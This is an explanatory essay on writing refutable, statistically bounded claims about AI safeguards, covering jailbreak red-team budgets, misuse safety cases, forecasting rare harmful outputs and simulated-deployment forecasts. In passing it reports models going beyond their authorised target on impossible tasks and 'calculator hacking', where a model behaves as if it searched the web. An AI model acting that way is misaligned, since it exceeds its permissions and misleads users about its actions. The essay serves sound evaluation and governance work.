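A company's lawyers may conclude from these cases that precise claims are dangerous. A claim such as "No universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of testing" could turn out to be false, while Altman's promise of "significant efforts" carries little such risk. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the ban gives AI companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all.

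Admitting failures can also hurt a company. The eight states cite OpenAI's own disclosures about the Hugging Face attack as evidence against it, and a competitor might respond by never publishing a list of incidents. But California also criticises OpenAI for leaving incidents off its list, so withholding them is risky too, at least once investigators can demand the records.

Lawmakers in both states have partly addressed the problem by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks. SB 53 also requires them to publish the results of their risk assessments, but developers can still fill both with vague language. California dropped the requirement to publish assessments of models that developers use internally. The state receives confidential summaries instead, so the public will learn least about the kind of use that led to the Hugging Face attack.

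The exception for reasonable statements in good faith should protect a developer that reports an honest measurement, even if new attacks later make it out of date. Its value depends on how courts interpret "reasonable", and a cautious lawyer won't want to rely on it before they have ruled. A clear rule that a dated test result, published with its method, counts as reasonable would give companies more reason to publish numbers. The Workado order instead discourages overbroad claims, since a seller who must show the evidence for each claim gains little from claiming more than the evidence supports.

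It is too early to tell which effect is larger. Anthropic published long risk reports in February and August 2026, after SB 53 took effect, so the law hasn't stopped every developer from publishing, though outsiders don't know what, if anything, the company's lawyers removed. If liability does make companies say less, their system cards over the next few years should contain fewer failure rates and more descriptions of effort than the 2025 cards.

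## Writing a claim about an AI safeguard that can be proved wrong

A developer that publishes a dated test result instead of a promise of effort can make its claim precise by naming the asset, attacker, budget, period and failure rate. The developer also has to state what would prove the claim wrong and when it stops applying.

### Nine parts of a refutable claim

| Part | What to write | Too vague |
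|---|---|---|
| System version | The exact model, filters and settings | "Our models" |
| Harm | The outcome the safeguard should prevent | "Misuse" |
| Attacker and budget | Skill, access, hours, money and software | "Determined attackers" |
| Period | The dates of the test | "Extensively tested" |
| Measure | What counts as a failure, and who judges it | "Broken" |
| Estimate and interval | A rate, the number of trials or hours, and a range | "0%" |
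| Known exclusions | Attacks, languages and products left out of the test | "No test is perfect" |
| Refuting observation | A result that would show the claim to be false | None |
| End | A date or event after which nobody should rely on the claim | None |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, already requires a model report to state which results would have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, the report must also state whether the developer registered in advance, publicly or with a credible third party, how it would interpret the results. Without advance registration, a developer can decide after the test what counts as a failure.

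A claim can include conditions and still be impossible to refute. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends conditional claims over absolute guarantees, and gives the example "AI System X is acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments." This claim specifies a use and a setting but no measure of failure, so no incident could contradict it. The paper treats it as a placeholder for more specific claims, and a developer who published only the placeholder would tell readers very little.

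Leaving out the number of trials can matter just as much. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it described a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 48% of the time. Astra did so in "0% of cases", but the sentence doesn't give the number of cases. Zero failures in 50 trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and zero in 5,000 with a rate of up to 0.06%. Astra is clearly better than Sol either way, but a customer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know how many trials there were. Six days after publication, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gained a caveat that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

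Not every sentence about safety needs all nine parts. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) sets a sensible boundary by defining a safety claim as a published assertion liable to inform governance, standards or procurement. That includes a figure that a board might use to cut its security budget, but not a reminder to turn on MFA.

### Rewriting "MFA blocks 99.9% of attacks"

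Microsoft's study of leaked passwords provides the best figures for a bounded version of the slogan.

| Original words | What they leave open | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "MFA" | Which accounts, and which kind of second factor | Any form of MFA on Microsoft business accounts |
| "blocks" | When this was true | stopped, in data published in 2023, |
| "99.9%" | How uncertain the figure is | 98.6% (95% interval 98.3% to 98.8%) |
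| "of attacks" | Whether hopeless guesses count | of attacks by people who already had the password |

With the remaining parts added, the claim becomes:

> Any form of MFA on Microsoft business accounts stopped 98.6% of account takeovers by attackers who already had the password and tried it (95% interval 98.3% to 98.8%; 7,861 accounts; data published in 2023). This figure does not cover attackers who steal session tokens with malware or persuade a help desk to reset a login. The claim would be false for current use if a repeat of the study found that attackers had taken over more than 2% of such accounts. The claim expires at the end of 2025.

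The interval accounts only for chance, not for takeovers that Microsoft's reviewers missed. The 2% threshold also allows for chance, because in a new sample of the same size the old rate would produce about 113 takeovers and a 2% rate about 157, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The two-year limit is a judgement, but anyone who read the claim in 2026 would know to look for a newer figure.

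### Rewriting "our model cannot be jailbroken"

Suppose a developer's red team spends 2,000 hours attacking a model and finds no universal jailbreak, and the developer announces, "Our model cannot be jailbroken." To find out how much the test supports, assume that red teamers discover universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour. The 3/n rule, with hours in place of trials, then gives the 95% upper bound:

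λ ≈ 3/2,000, or about one per 670 hours

If outsiders spend 10,000 hours a month attacking the released model, the test result is consistent with an average of up to about 15 finds a month. At that rate, the first would typically come within about two days. The red team would need 30,000 hours without a find to rule out an average of more than one a month.

The developer could truthfully write:

> From 1 September to 30 November 2026, 40 paid red teamers spent 2,000 hours attacking Model M 3.1 with its filters on. They found no universal jailbreak, which we define as a method that gets useful answers to at least eight of our ten questions about biological weapons. Two specialists judged the answers. If the rate of discovery is constant, its 95% upper bound is one universal jailbreak per 670 hours. We tested only in English and did not test automated attacks. Seven or more universal jailbreaks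 in another 2,000 hours of the same testing would refute this bound. This claim expires on 31 May 2027, or earlier if we change the model or its filters or anyone finds a universal jailbreak.

If the true rate were at the bound, another 2,000 hours of testing would produce three jailbreaks on average, and seven or more only about 3% of the time. Even six jailbreaks would not refute the claim, because 2,000 hours can rule out so little. The developer therefore also needs the ending condition, so that people stop relying on the old test after a single jailbreak, even though it doesn't refute the rate.

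Even a bound of 15 finds a month is too favourable if outside attackers are more effective than the red team. The multipliers in this table are invented.

| Change to the assumptions | Upper bound on finds per month |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| The judges miss one successful jailbreak in five | 19 |
| Specialists who work 20 times as fast as the red team supply one outside hour in ten | 44 |
| Every attacker uses AI tools that do ten hours' work in one | 150 |

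Judges miss some successful jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues write that their own evaluation has a non-trivial false negative rate, so their count of jailbreaks may be too low. AI tools also make hours a poor measure of effort, because one person can leave an automated attack running all night. The developer should therefore also state the number of queries and their cost.

A constant rate of discovery is doubtful even for human testers, because a large total of testing hours can consist mostly of short attempts, as it did in Anthropic's first bounty. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) avoids assuming a constant rate by plotting a discovery curve, which gives the probability that testers have found a jailbreak by the first, second or later strategy they try. If a developer plotted the same curve against hours per person, readers could see whether testing stopped before most discoveries would happen.

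The bound could also be far too pessimistic, since many outside hours would come from people who give up quickly.

### From effort to expected harm

A board also needs to know how much harm a jailbreak would lead to. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could estimate this for novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

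Experts write a set of harmful requests representative of what a novice would ask. Red teamers try to get them answered, and the developer plots how many requests each red teamer gets answered against the time they spend evading safeguards. A separate team measures how much time a red teamer would have lost to a ban, and the developer adds that time instead of banning accounts. The red teamers earn more for succeeding and own no shares in the company, so they have no reason to hold back.

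The developer then puts this effort into a model of expected yearly harm:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average harm from a successful one, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards delay success, so an attacker who needs r answers and must spend time E(r) getting past the safeguards reaches the same chance of success E(r) later. Subtracting the harm expected without the AI system gives the harm the system adds.

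Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack, and with an unguarded model each has a 5% chance of success after 30 days and none before. If half of them persist that long, 2.5 attacks succeed on average. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days and only one person in ten persists for 90, the average falls to 0.5. A critic who thinks three in ten would persist can change that one input and get 1.5, but couldn't do the same with a rating such as "low".

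Clymer and colleagues also simulated the release of a universal jailbreak after deployment. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold, so a developer that kept a promise to fix the problem or restrict access within one month would act in time. A one-month response would be too slow for an attack that takes a few days.

The paper doesn't compare the model with actual misuse, so the error in these results hasn't been measured. Clymer and colleagues call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and accept that some of its assumptions are false, though they argue that developers can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that attempts are independent, but a jailbreak posted online would help many attackers at once. Another is that AI affects risk only through the time an attack takes. Choosing a cautious value for every input can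 also produce false alarms that lead developers to restrict harmless products.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A model may answer a harmful prompt only once in 100,000 tries on average. If users send 100,000 such prompts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%, but a test of 1,000 would probably find none. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict such failures from small tests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

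Instead of recording only whether the model refused, they measured each prompt's probability p of producing a specified harmful output. They converted it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

where one prompt in n has a score above ψ. Extending the line gives an estimate for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

The researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores missed by a factor of about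 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line fitted to the highest scores.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word, and the average error was a factor of only about 1.5. In both kinds of test, the small and large sets of prompts came from the same source, and they did not study attackers who adapt to the model's replies. A developer could therefore use the method to forecast the effect of more traffic, but not of better attacks.

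Another method estimates the risk from a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and reweight the results to reflect the original model. With 500 samples, this can estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. Direct sampling would need about 30,000 harmless answers just to rule out a rate that high.

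### Checking forecasts after release

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts against larger sets of artificial prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared forecasts with how OpenAI's models behaved in real use. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. An AI grader counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or deceiving the user about a tool. After release, the same grader examined the new model's real conversations.

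The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Rate for the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues report that their median forecast across three releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web.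 The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product.

The researchers had registered three hypotheses in advance, and the results did not support the main one. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. The forecasts were more accurate than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, and these large changes are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

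Registration also lets readers see what changed. The team submitted forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and submitted new ones on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main forecasts were therefore blind but not strictly made before the release. The team later found that it had entered one of the previous model's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and correcting the error made its method look worse.

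One of the registered hypotheses was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more, which is close to a complete refutable claim. The team found none in roughly 700,000 replies, and assumed that its audit would notice anything that happened at least ten times. But 0.003% of a billion replies is 30,000, so a popular product could still fail many times even if the bound is well supported.

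OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) used the method to forecast that about 0.056% of replies, or 56 per 100,000, would potentially violate the company's harassment policy before other safeguards acted. OpenAI warned that such estimates can have significant biases. Past forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which suggests that the actual rate should fall between about 37 and 84 per 100,000 roughly half the time. OpenAI also included forecasts for its internal coding agents in the later card for GPT-6 Astra.

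These forecasts provide little information about determined attackers because they start from ordinary conversations. OpenAI also says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

### Scoring a developer's past claims

Once a developer has made several claims with probabilities, outsiders can score them. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each stated probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't:

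Brier score = average of (f − o)<sup>2</sup>

Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here are three invented forecasts.

| Claim | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will report a universal jailbreak within three months | 99% | False | 0.98 |
| The filters will flag fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests | 90% | True | 0.01 |
| Engineers will fix every reported flaw within a week | 80% | True | 0.04 |

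The average score is 0.34, worse than answering 50% every time, even though two of the three claims came true. If the developer had given the first claim a 70% chance, the average would have been 0.18.

A developer gets the best expected Brier score by stating their true confidence in a claim. If they believe the claim has probability q and state f, the expected penalty is q(1 − f)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − q)f<sup>2</sup>. This is smallest when f equals q, so exaggerating makes the expected score worse.

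The Brier score is less useful for claims of near-certainty. The penalty for a failed claim is 0.98 at 99% confidence and 0.9998 at 99.99%, although the second developer allowed for only a hundredth as much risk. A logarithmic score, the kind Williams and colleagues used for their registered tests, separates the two better. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the two failures receive penalties of 4.6 and 9.2. A failed claim made with 100% confidence receives an infinite penalty, which seems fair for a claim that something "cannot" happen.

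Three forecasts are far too few to judge a developer, which could also improve its average by adding easy ones. A better test is to compare its score with that of a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change from the last model. The developer also has to publish each claim before the outcome is known, with a date and a way to settle it, and avoid phrases such as "very low risk," which can't be scored.

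### Gaming, disclosure, rare disasters and careless readers

Developers may learn to improve a published number without making the system safer. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. The paper warns that developers may increasingly train models to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak. That would narrow the gap between the two rates without protecting against jailbreaks that look different. Outside testers can reduce this problem by keeping some attacks secret and replacing them regularly. Registering the claim before testing also helps, because reviewers can then distinguish a prediction from an explanation made up afterwards (*Reproducibility*, 2025). But a developer can still register a flattering measure, so someone else should have a say in choosing it.

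A detailed claim could also help attackers. Someone who reads "We tested only in English" might try another language. The MLCommons benchmark treats disclosure as irreversible and weighs each release against the worst realistic harm it could cause. Most of the nine parts carry little of this risk, because knowing that 2,000 hours of testing found nothing doesn't help anyone write a jailbreak. If the details of an exclusion are sensitive, the developer could give those details to a regulator or outside reviewer and say publicly only that an untested category exists. Customers would still know that the claim has a gap, though not exactly what it is.

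Nobody can build up a track record of predicting catastrophes. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, and society can't wait for a few disasters to see whether a developer's estimates were right. But developers can score predictions about earlier steps, such as how many planted attacks the monitor will catch or how quickly staff will shut a model down in an unannounced drill. Good results would make a safety argument more credible but wouldn't validate its final probability, which also depends on how many people want to cause a disaster and how capable they are.

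Finally, readers may treat even a bounded claim as absolute. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that people routinely treat limited evidence about AI systems as more conclusive than it is, and retellings of Anthropic's classifier results lost their qualifications within weeks. Developers can't prevent this, but they can write the summary themselves and put the limit in the same sentence as the result: "We found no universal jailbreak in 2,000 hours, which still allows for up to 15 a month after release." Anyone quoting the result without the limit would then have to cut the sentence deliberately. Before publication, the developer could also ask a few outsiders how many jailbreaks they expect after reading the sentence, and rewrite it if most say zero.

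### When to write "we do not know"

Sometimes the evidence is too imprecise to support a decision. If a board would accept one universal jailbreak a month but not ten, a test result consistent with anything from zero to 15 a month doesn't show whether the rate is acceptable. The calibrated answer is "We do not know", even though the 2,000-hour result is correct.

The same answer applies when no test resembles the attacker. Tests by paid red teamers working in English provide almost no evidence about what a government team could do with a year and its own automated tools. An expert could still guess at a probability, but if several experts gave answers between 1% and 90%, publishing the average would hide their disagreement. "We do not know" also does not mean 50%, and nobody should put even odds on a novice causing a catastrophe with a given model this year just because the exact probability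 is unknown.

Developers could use "we do not know" to avoid awkward questions, so they should say what they don't know, what evidence would settle it and what they will do in the meantime. A developer could write, "We do not know whether automated attacks can find a universal jailbreak in Model M 3.1. We will commission a test with a budget of $100,000 by 31 March 2027, and until then only verified laboratories can use the model for biology." An outsider can check whether the test took place and whether the restriction held.

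Regulators have to accept such answers, or developers will have a reason to hide their uncertainty. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* recommends honest limits on the assurance governments ask for. A rule that a model must be impossible to jailbreak would reward the developers most willing to claim that theirs is. A regulator could instead require a minimum amount of testing, a stated bound and restrictions on uses the tests didn't cover.
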